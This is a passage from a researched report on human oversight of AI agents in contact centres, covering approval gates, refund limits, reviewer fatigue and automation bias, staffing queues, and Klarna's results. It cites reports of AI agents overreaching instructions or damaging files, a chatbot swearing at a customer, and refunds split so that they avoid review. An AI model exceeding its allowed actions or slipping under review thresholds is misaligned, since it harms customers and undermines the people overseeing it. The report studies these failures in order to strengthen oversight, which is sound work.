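Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. Suppose they refuse 5% of correct refunds, and each of these refusals costs $20 because the customer comes back and an operator has to sort it out. That adds about $0.98 to the average cost of a review and raises the limit from $214 to $284. If waiting costs another $1 per case in abandoned chats and annoyed customers, the limit rises by a further $71.

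Any monetary value placed on some harms would be arbitrary. A company could estimate the cost of the operator time needed to restore a stolen account, but hardly the cost of a stranger having read private messages. In these cases, the type of action should determine the control regardless of the amount, so a new payout account needs approval even if the next refund is only €5.

People can also get around a value limit by splitting payments. With a limit of $214, a customer who wants $1,000 could ask for five refunds of $200, and none of them would reach a reviewer. An AI agent could also avoid review by accident, for example by refunding a long hotel stay one night at a time. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to a customer over a period such as 30 days. It should also apply to the total paid into each bank account, because a thief might use one bank account to collect refunds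 from many stolen customer accounts. Carter recommends hard caps on the number of actions per hour as well as on the amount, which would limit the damage when an error affects many customers at once.

### How existing products differ

Bengio and colleagues write that AWS, LangChain and OpenAI have arrived at the same basic process, in which the AI agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after that person makes an explicit decision, which the system records. But the products differ in who that person is and which software then carries out the action. In the OpenAI agent that Bengio and colleagues describe, for example, users confirm consequential actions themselves and must watch the agent on sensitive sites, and the agent declines some high-risk tasks.

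The earlier example of an employee booking time off described AWS's two built-in designs for its Bedrock AI agents, user confirmation and return of control. With user confirmation, the agent carries out the action once the user approves it. With return of control, the agent hands the proposed action to the company's application, which can change it, run its own checks, and then execute or refuse it. AWS considers both best suited to cases where the user is also the approver. For a separate reviewer, it recommends Step Functions, a service that pauses a process and generates a one-time code for it. An approval application shows the reviewer the proposed action and returns the code with her decision.

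| Design | Who decides | Choices | What carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, user confirmation | Usually the user | Confirm or reject | The AI agent |
| AWS, return of control | Usually the user | Edit, confirm or reject | The company's application |
| AWS, Step Functions | A separate reviewer | Approve or reject | The paused process |
| LangChain | Whoever the developer chooses | Approve, edit, reject or respond | The AI agent's tool |
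| Cloudflare, Workflows | One or more approvers | Approve or reject | The paused process |
| Stripe | A different user from the requester | Approve or deny | The payment system |

User confirmation alone would not authorise Ms Varga's refund, but return of control could work if the application sent the proposal to a reviewer instead of back to her. But return of control applies to a whole group of actions, so the developer would have to put changing a payout account in a different group from harmless actions such as looking up a booking.

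Cloudflare's design can hold an approval request for months or years without keeping the AI agent running. It can also require approval from several people, counting each person only once. Few customers would wait even a day for a refund, so the main benefit for a contact centre is that a pending request survives a lost connection or a restart.

### Sampled reviews and standing approvals

Reviewers can also check a sample of the actions that do not need approval. Hall suggests approving every high-risk action and reviewing 5–20% of low-risk ones. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 small refunds in a month and 200 of them are wrong. If reviewers check a random 10% and miss 30% of the errors, they will see about 20 wrong refunds and stop 14. The other 186 are still paid. At $3 per review and $50 per wrong refund, the 1,000 reviews cost $3,000 and save $700.

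The sample is therefore a poor way to prevent losses, but it helps the company notice when the AI agent gets worse. In this example, reviewers find errors in 1.4% of the refunds they check. If the company knows they miss 30% of errors, it can divide 1.4% by 0.7 and estimate the true error rate at 2%. With a sample of this size, chance could easily move that estimate by a percentage point in either direction, so the company would need a larger sample, or several months of data, to detect a small change. The sample also has to be random, because reviewers who choose unusual-looking cases will find more errors but learn less about the other refunds.

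A standing approval lets a reviewer approve a pattern once, so that later actions matching it go ahead without another review. AWS advises keeping each pattern narrow, recording it so that the company can revoke it, and excluding high-risk actions or asking for regular reconfirmation. A travel company might approve refunds of a €6 seat fee to the original card whenever its records show that the seat was unavailable. It should not approve "all refunds", which AWS says would remove human oversight from a whole class of actions. Even a narrow pattern can go out of date. For instance, if the airline starts refunding the fee itself, customers could receive it twice.

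### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be ill, in a meeting or busy with other requests. If no answer arrives within the time limit, the gate has to treat the silence as a refusal. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back on a safe option, usually blocking the action. Cloudflare's sample for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 and times out after seven days. Stripe lets requests expire after 14 days. Hall suggests limits of five minutes for actions that a customer is waiting for and 60 for internal approvals, which are much closer to what a contact centre needs.

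The system should refuse to accept approval for an expired request and make the AI agent or operator submit a new proposal based on the current records. Suppose the request for Ms Varga's refund expires, and she phones the next morning and gets the refund from an operator. If a reviewer then finds the old request and can still approve it, the company could pay her twice.

Delaying a protective action can be dangerous. When a customer reports that someone has stolen her account, waiting gives the thief more time to use it. The AI agent should be able to freeze payments immediately, because the company can easily lift a freeze. A reviewer should have to approve lifting it, since a thief would also ask for that.

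Backup reviewers can also come from outside customer service. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) describes a finance manager approving a refund from Slack, a workplace messaging program. This may shorten the wait, but a short message on a phone has little room for two payment records and a policy, so the manager needs a link to the full evidence. The company may want to disable the approval button until she opens that link.

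The customer should know what she is waiting for. Silence during a call makes people think that something has gone wrong, so Hall recommends a spoken explanation followed by hold music. The AI agent might tell Ms Varga: "A colleague has to approve this refund. I haven't sent any money yet. Approval usually takes about three minutes, or I can message you when we have an answer." This makes it clear that the refund is not certain, whereas "I'm processing your refund" would sound like a promise even though the reviewer might refuse it.

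If Ms Varga chooses to wait, the AI agent can help her with something else that does not depend on the new payout account. If she hangs up, the answer should go to the contact details the company already had on file. A message sent only to an address given during the call might reach an impostor, and the real Ms Varga would not learn that someone had tried to redirect her money.

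## How reliably people catch the AI's mistakes

An approval gate stops a wrong refund only if the reviewer notices that it is wrong. Human sign-off depends on her being competent, informed, attentive and free to refuse. To judge Ms Varga's refund, she has to know that hotels place temporary holds, have the current status of both charges in front of her, check it, and be able to say no without being penalised. If any of these conditions fails, her approval may only add a delay.

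No contact centre appears to have published how often its reviewers miss the AI's mistakes. The closest data are Ni and colleagues' figures on mismatched drafts at Alibaba, but sending a draft is different from approving a payment. Most of the evidence below comes from other fields, such as programming, recruitment, teaching and the courts.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of a machine's proposals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, credits the concept to Mosier, and much of the early research concerned aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer makes the first kind of error if she refunds a temporary hold because the AI agent proposed it, and the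 second if she misses a stolen account because her screen showed no fraud warning. Adding warnings to an approval screen can therefore cause new mistakes, because reviewers may start to take a missing warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests pile up. Automation bias, the tendency to trust the AI too much, can affect even the first request of the day. Sending a reviewer fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it will not do much about automation bias.

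Both problems are older than language models. In 1983 Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it this way: the more a system can do by itself, the more its human operator loses the skills and awareness needed when it fails. If an AI agent in a contact centre settles every ordinary double charge, the reviewer sees only the unusual ones and slowly forgets what an ordinary one looks like.

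In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey treated automation bias and complacency, the failure to monitor a system that usually works, as related problems of attention. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, as many operators do. But researchers have also found it in people with a single task, possibly because the machine's output was hard to check. Giving a reviewer no other duties may therefore reduce the bias without eliminating it.

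### Competence

Expertise protects reviewers from AI mistakes to some extent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, on judgements about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the lay people 75.5%. Participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, so the wrong labels caused some of the errors.

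People doing their own jobs may catch more mistakes than these rates suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work resembling their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully.

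A trained operator who reviews refunds has more reason to check, but her expertise has limits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts relied too heavily on AI, especially in areas just outside their own. A reviewer who knows hotel billing well may know little about travel insurance, and her approval queue could contain refunds for both.

### Information

A competent reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if the request does not make clear what will happen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects (some reports involved both). One such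 prompt requested permission to run a file called "setup.py". It looked routine, but approving it let the agent run whatever the file contained.

A contact centre would make the same mistake if its approval screen read "Run refund procedure 14 on booking 88213". The 290 reports describe problems that people chose to publish, so they show how review fails but not how often.

People can also review well with AI help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court cases in which one side had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked each case against a list of legal requirements, with an AI recommendation on each requirement. They caught most of the wrong recommendations and generally did better than unassisted people or the AI alone. Checking one requirement at a time may have made the errors easier to see. A reviewer could check a refund the same way, deciding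 separately whether the second charge is a completed payment, whether the customer has proved her identity, and whether the policy allows the new account.

Callers can also deceive staff by impersonating customers, in which case a refund may go to the wrong person even if every other detail is correct.

### Attention

The largest recent test of attention concerns Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software and used to ask the user's permission before most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

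This figure warrants caution because Anthropic published it to promote an automated check that replaces most of these prompts. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they resembled the crowd workers more than the experts in the survey above. A reviewer who pays out her employer's money would probably read more carefully.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier than the others.

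The miss rate was lower in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants decided whether an AI agent could take actions that went beyond their instructions. Those who made every decision as it came up approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. The two experiments differ too much to average, but in both, people asked for permission approved many actions they should have stopped.

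Records of real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the later article gives 97%. These high approval rates are as ambiguous as the low edit rate discussed earlier. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

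The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented to them. This could be because people think harder about a whole plan in ordinary language than about a single command, or because plans need changing more often.

### Fairness and the freedom to refuse

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human review makes decisions fairer. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

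The researchers first had 528 people from Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then trained software to predict the results from each person's details. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if they chose well. One group had no AI, and another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned this group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

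The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, because the professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The professionals often overruled the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but this did not protect the applicants, because they did not overrule it more often when it discriminated, even after a warning.

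The jobs and loans were artificial, so the results may not carry over to refunds. The experiment also didn't cover everything people mean by fairness. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in fairness, which a choice between two profiles can hardly measure. A contact centre could run its own test by giving reviewers pairs of hardship requests that differ only in the customer's name and comparing the decisions.

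In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. A reviewer in a contact centre could feel the same pressure to refuse a refund the customer deserves if managers praise low refund totals, or to approve an undeserved one if they praise short queues.

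The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends such guidelines and giving people data on their performance and possible biases. For refunds, a guideline could be as concrete as "reject if either charge is still pending", which a reviewer can cite when asked why she held up a payment.

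### Why more review can catch fewer errors

If reviewers pay less attention as they handle more requests, asking for more approvals can make a company less safe. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer gets 200 requests in a shift, including 4 wrong ones spread evenly through the day. She catches 90% of the errors in the first 50 requests. Her catch rate then falls by one percentage point with each request until it levels off at 30%.

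| Requests | Catch rate | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 51–110 | Falls from 89% to 30% | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| 111–200 | 30% | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| All 200 | 54% on average | 4.0 | 2.15 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 requests containing 4 errors and catches about 2.2 of them. If the software instead sends her only the 50 riskiest requests, these contain 80% of the errors (3.2), and she catches 90% of those, she catches about 2.9. She stops more errors with a quarter of the work, even though nobody looks at the other 150 requests.

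The 50 requests that the software selects as risky must contain at least 60% of the errors, or reviewing everything would be better. If it chose 50 at random, they would on average contain one error, and the reviewer would catch 0.9 errors. A value limit is one way to choose, but a large refund is not necessarily wrong, so the software also needs to check for other signs, such as a new payout account.

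The order of the requests also matters. If she could review the riskiest 50 first and then all the others, she would catch about 3.2 errors. The last 150 reviews would add only a third of an error. Even that small gain is hard to get in live service, because requests arrive mixed together and customers are waiting for answers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gets the same shape from a simulation. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, with a risk score for each, and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. Her chance of catching an error is

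*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of requests she has reviewed and *C* is her capacity, the number she can review before she tires. With a capacity of 50, she catches every error up to the 50th request, half at the 75th and 20% from the 90th onwards. Fewest dangerous actions got through when the software sent her 72% of all actions. At that level she and the software missed 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when she had to review everything. With a capacity of only 10, the best share was 64%, and the misses were 56% and 69%.

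No people took part in the simulation, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in any normal refund queue. The simulation therefore shows that the effect is possible, but a contact centre would have to measure its own reviewers' capacity.

Anthropic's testers provide a rough check with real people. If a reviewer caught 17% of errors in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, she would catch about 0.3 errors by reviewing all 200 requests and about 0.5 by reviewing only the riskiest 50. The shorter queue still does better, but both results are very poor. Reducing the number of requests is not enough if the reviewer was hardly reading them.

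### What improves review

Software can reduce the number of requests a person reviews by approving or blocking the clear cases first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had mostly approved. However, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and Anthropic said it does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. It is probably better for a contact centre to use such a check to shorten the queue and keep a human reviewer for critical actions.

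Letting people set rules in advance also reduces the number of approval requests, but it can make oversight less effective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the AI agent's overreach than those who decided on each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a company should test a standing approval on past cases before relying on it.

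Warnings should also be used sparingly. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) describes a call centre where most operators ignored the software's alerts about customers' attitude. One operator complained that it judged attitude by volume and often mistook normal speech for a problem. These findings come from interviews rather than measurements, but operators would probably also ignore a fraud warning that was usually wrong.

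**Effects in plain words.** *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone, as the approval screen for Ms Varga's refund did. The uninformative prompts that Zhong and colleagues collected show why this matters. Neither work measures how many more errors people catch with a better screen.

A company can measure that itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a good design. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other arranged them around the combined consequences of the AI agent's actions. Any difference in results between those two must come from the arrangement. With 20 people per screen, a study can detect only large differences, so a contact centre would want more reviewers or more cases.

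**Evidence beside the proposal.** Reviewers need evidence they can check quickly, which is different from an explanation. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect.

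For Ms Varga's refund, showing the payment record with "pending" highlighted would therefore be better than showing a paragraph on why the charge looks like a duplicate. This counts against AWS's advice to include the AI agent's reasoning. Anthropic had a similar problem with its automated check, which did worse when its input included the coding agent's own messages and tool results. The developers removed the messages to prevent the agent's arguments from leading the check to a bad decision, and such arguments may sway a person just as easily.

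The reviewer could check the two payment records and note whether they show a duplicate, a hold or two bookings before the software reveals what the AI agent proposed. *Trusting the Tool* reports that research in other fields has found that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also mean missing good advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two ways of helping people with 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed no sign of over-reliance, but when the AI was right, their accuracy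 was 25.1 points lower than that of people who saw its answers. That would put them about 8 points below people with no help. Deciding first also takes longer, so it makes most sense for actions where one wrong approval is very expensive, such as approving a new payout account.

Anthropic's experiment planted errors safely by changing only the text of the approval prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. A contact centre could likewise test reviewers with faulty payment proposals, recording each decision and discarding the payment. It should also plant correct proposals that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

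The company has to plant enough errors to estimate the miss rate precisely. If reviewers miss 30 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between about 21% and 39%. The company also has to record when in the shift each test case appeared, so that it can replace the fatigue curve assumed above with one measured from its own staff.

It is less clear that planted cases make people more careful. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Reviewers might do better if they expect planted errors and quickly learn which ones they missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for feedback on their decisions, which is a reason to try this but doesn't show that it works.

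**Time targets that do not penalise rejections.** Approving an action often takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written reason and a difficult message to the customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that findings on time pressure are mixed, so longer deadlines may help less than making approval and rejection equally easy.

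A company could make rejection easier by offering ready-made reasons, having the AI agent draft the message to the customer, and leaving rejected cases out of the reviewer's average handling time. It could also make approval slightly harder, for example by asking the reviewer to select the charge she is refunding. If the only matching charge is marked "pending", she may notice that it is a hold before the money is sent. Reviewers' pay is also worth checking, because a bonus for volume, like the one that may have affected operators' effort at Alibaba, rewards them for choosing whichever option is faster.

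## How many people oversight needs and how their work is organised

While a reviewer checks one refund, other requests arrive, so approvals and takeovers form a queue. Requests come irregularly, so three may arrive in one minute and none in the next two. A team with just enough people for the average load falls behind in busy minutes and cannot use idle minutes to work ahead.

Suppose an AI agent handles 2,000 contacts an hour, 6% of them need approval, and each approval takes 90 seconds. Reviewing those 120 requests takes 10,800 seconds of work an hour, which would keep three reviewers constantly busy. Planners call this a load of 3. With only three reviewers, the queue would tend to keep growing, so the company needs at least four.

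### How long a request waits

Contact centres commonly estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, handling times also vary at random, any reviewer can take any request, and no one hangs up.

Let *a* be the load, *N* the number of reviewers and *s* the average review time. The chance that a new request has to wait is

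*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where *X* = (*a*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k*/*k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The average wait is then

*W* = *C* × *s*/(*N* − *a*)

With a load of 3 and four reviewers, the terms in *S* are 1, 3, 4.5 and 4.5, which are the relative chances that zero, one, two or three reviewers are busy. *X*, the relative chance that all four are busy, is 13.5. A request therefore waits in 13.5 of 26.5 cases, or 51%, and the average wait is 0.51 × 90 seconds, about 46 seconds.

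| Share needing approval | Reviewers | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute | Time each reviewer is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4 | 46 seconds | 26% | 75% |
| 6% | 5 | 11 seconds | 6% | 60% |
| 6% | 6 | 3 seconds | 1% | 50% |
| 8% | 4 | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually | 100% |
| 8% | 5 | 50 seconds | 28% | 80% |
| 8% | 6 | 13 seconds | 8% | 67% |

A lower value limit or a new fraud rule could easily raise the share of contacts that need a reviewer from 6% to 8%. That adds only 40 requests among 2,000 contacts, but it raises the load from 3 to 4. Four reviewers can no longer keep up, and the company needs a fifth to bring the wait back to roughly what it was. Anyone who changes an escalation trigger or an approval rule should therefore work out the new load first.

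Reading more carefully has the same effect, because the load also rises to 4 if each review takes 120 seconds instead of 90. If four reviewers with the original 120 requests spend only 60 seconds on each review, the average wait drops from 46 seconds to about 5. A manager who watches only the waiting time would see a large improvement, even if reviewers had achieved it by no longer opening the payment record.

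Keeping waits short also means reviewers are idle some of the time. With five reviewers and a load of 3, the company pays for 150 seconds of staff time for every 90-second review. The cost of a review in the value-limit formula should include the 60 idle seconds.

Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. Ten separate teams, each receiving 120 requests an hour, would need five reviewers each, or 50 in total, for an average wait of 11 seconds. If they shared one queue, 34 reviewers could handle all 1,200 requests with an average wait of about 8 seconds. But the formula assumes that all 34 are equally good at every kind of request. A company that sends hotel refunds and insurance claims to different experts loses some of this saving but gains reviewers who understand the requests they handle.

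Takeovers usually need far more people than approvals. If 10% of the 2,000 contacts end in an eight-minute takeover and each operator handles one chat at a time, takeovers keep almost 27 operators busy on average, nine times the load from approvals. All these figures count only people at their desks, so the company must employ more. Keeping five reviewers on duty day and night takes 840 hours a week. If each employee has 30 hours a week for reviewing after breaks, leave and training, the company needs 28 employees.

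Some customers hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else, so the formula can overstate the wait. A company should not count those abandoned requests as successes, though. The formula's assumption of a steady average is a bigger problem.

### When many cases arrive at once

A single fault can give hundreds of customers the same problem. A payment provider's system may go down, or an update may make the AI agent treat every hotel hold as a second charge. An outage also fills the ordinary telephone queue, so operators who might have helped with approvals are busy too.

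Suppose a fault raises the share needing approval from 6% to 20% for half an hour. Requests now arrive at 400 an hour, but five reviewers can finish only 200, so they end the half-hour 100 requests behind. The last customer in the queue waits about 30 minutes. Once the rate returns to 120 an hour, the team needs another 75 minutes to clear the backlog. If requests expire after five minutes, as Hall suggested for customers who are waiting, the queue stays short, but about half the requests expire unanswered once waits reach that limit. Many of those customers will try again, which adds to the load.

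The company could keep reserve staff, but it would need at least 11 reviewers instead of five to keep up with 400 requests an hour, and the extra six would have little to do on a normal day. Training other operators to approve actions when needed is cheaper, but it only works if their own customers can wait. The company could also use on-call staff. Sacra's analysis *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* interprets the Swedish payments company's trial of flexible shifts as a way to add people when demand spikes. However, people who work only occasionally would then be reviewing the AI agent on the day it makes unfamiliar mistakes.

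The company can also offer callbacks, which move work to a quieter hour without reducing it. They may add work, because the operator has to reach the customer and check her identity again. A callback would suit Ms Varga's refund, but not a case where a thief is emptying a customer's account.

The third option is to stop the AI agent on the affected topic. The parcel company DPD disabled part of its chatbot in 2024 after the chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem criticising the company, according to TechRadar's *The hidden vigilance tax of AI in customer experience*. Switching off a topic prevents further errors, but people still have to answer the customers. If hotel billing makes up 15% of the 2,000 contacts, sending all of those contacts to operators at eight minutes each would create a load of 40.

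A company that stops a topic therefore needs a simpler replacement, such as a fixed message saying that the company knows about the double charges and will correct every affected account. Staff can then find the accounts and fix them together, which takes far less time than hundreds of separate chats. The batch of corrections needs a more careful review than any single refund, because one mistake would affect every customer on the list.

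When approval requests pile up, it is safer to put stolen accounts and customers in hardship first and let routine refunds wait than to loosen the approval rules until the queue clears. If a fault in the AI agent is causing the surge, the incoming requests are the ones most likely to be wrong.

### What Klarna reported and what others inferred

Klarna's own statements support a more limited account than the common story that the buy-now-pay-later company replaced its operators with AI and then regretted it.

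In February 2024 Klarna announced first-month results for an assistant built with OpenAI. According to the press release, which FF News copied as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations and did as much work as 700 full-time operators. Klarna also claimed that satisfaction matched that of human operators, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. OpenAI published some of the same figures.

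These are a company's figures about its own product. The number of conversations is a count, but the 700 operators are an estimate of equivalent work. If a full-time operator works 160 hours a month, each of the 700 would have to finish about 20 conversations an hour. That is hard to reconcile with 11 minutes per problem, unless operators handled several chats at once, the 11 minutes included waiting, or many of the AI conversations were very short. Technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the assistant that year, found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him describing it as "basically" a filter in front of customer support.

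An assistant that hands difficult cases to people keeps the easier ones, so equal satisfaction scores do not show that it would do as well as a person on the same case. When Alibaba assigned its AI agent at random, ratings fell.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He also wanted customers to know that they would always be able to reach a person. In the remarks that Ivanova quotes, he then immediately mentioned the need to invest in the quality of human support, so he may partly have meant that Klarna had spent too little on its operators, although many reports treated his comments as an admission that the AI had failed.

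The hiring was also smaller than the headlines suggested, as the pilot had only two freelancers, who could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from such freelancers, was still not replacing employees who left. The trade publication CX Dive reported that Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg one aim was to replace the thousands of workers Klarna used through outside firms. A new freelancer might therefore take over an existing operator's work rather than add to the workforce.

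The spokesperson also told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, that response times had improved by 82% since launch, and that repeat issues were down 25%. These look like the 2024 figures repeated, because a fall from 11 minutes to two is 82% and the other two numbers are identical. They are therefore weak evidence of how the assistant was performing a year later.

Later that month, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had remained steady and that customer-service costs had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction over two years, according to CX Dive (2025). The cost figure is more informative than an estimate of how many operators would be needed to do the assistant's work. But the two years began in early 2023, well before Klarna announced the assistant, so AI cannot have caused all of the fall.

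Some press accounts went further than these statements. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* says that Klarna effectively replaced 700 people with a chatbot, and that quality then declined and customers were dissatisfied. The 700 was Klarna's estimate of how many people's work the assistant did, not a count of people who lost their jobs. The figure happens to match the size of a layoff in 2022, but the headline of TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* says the two are unrelated. The evidence for a decline in quality is largely Siemiatkowski's remark, which included no measurement and is hard to reconcile with Klarna's claim that satisfaction held steady.

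By November 2025 the estimate had risen to 853 full-time operators, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) adds that Siemiatkowski put the savings at $60 million. In February 2026 Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022 and that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) again credits "AI-enabled productivity gains". These 2026 figures don't show how many people now answer Klarna's customers or supervise its assistant. They cover the whole company, including its engineers, and an employee headcount would normally leave out operators who work for outside firms.

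According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, signed in February 2026, customers can ask for a human operator if the assistant cannot solve their problem, or request a callback through the website. After customers contact first-line support, Klarna asks them whether it resolved their problem and whether they were satisfied. Asking both is sensible, because resolution and satisfaction differed widely at Alibaba.

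Access to a person may not stay equal, though. *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) reports Siemiatkowski's prediction that talking to a real person will become "a VIP thing" for which customers may pay extra. Customers who cannot pay their rent would be among those most likely to need that service and least able to buy it.

### What surveys can say about staffing

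People in this debate often cite surveys as evidence that companies need more staff. CX Dive cites a March 2025 survey by Five9, in which 86% of customers rated empathy and human connection above a quick response, and a 2024 survey by Verint, in which more than two-thirds had had a bad experience with a chatbot. Both companies sell contact-centre software, including AI, so they have an interest in how people see the problem. Neither result shows how many operators a company should employ. Customers who prefer empathy in general may still want a quick response to a simple request, such as one for a receipt.

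Ivanova reports on a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI and consulting. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the promised return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. These results are a reason to be cautious about cutting staff before an AI agent has proved effective, but they cover AI of every kind, so they don't show how large a team should be. A company's own records of escalations and handling times are more useful for deciding that than any of these surveys.

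### The work that remains for operators

When an AI agent takes the easy cases, the operators' average case gets harder. Suppose 70% of cases take four minutes and 30% take 12, for an average of 6.4 minutes. If the AI agent handles all the short ones, the operators' average rises to 12 minutes, although nobody is working more slowly. An operator who still has a seven-minute target will then miss it on almost every case or have to rush to meet it.

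*Customer service shifts toward agentic AI* (Veiga, 2026) quotes analyst Zeus Kerravala saying that traditional measures such as average handling time no longer matter as much. This is his opinion, given at an event that featured software vendors, not a count of companies that have dropped targets for these measures.

Operators also lose the short, friendly cases that used to give them a rest between difficult ones, and customers who arrive after a failed chat with an AI agent may already be angry. The best evidence so far that this affects the service is the Alibaba experiment, in which operators put less visible effort into emotional chats that they took over late. The experiment did not measure stress or how many operators quit.

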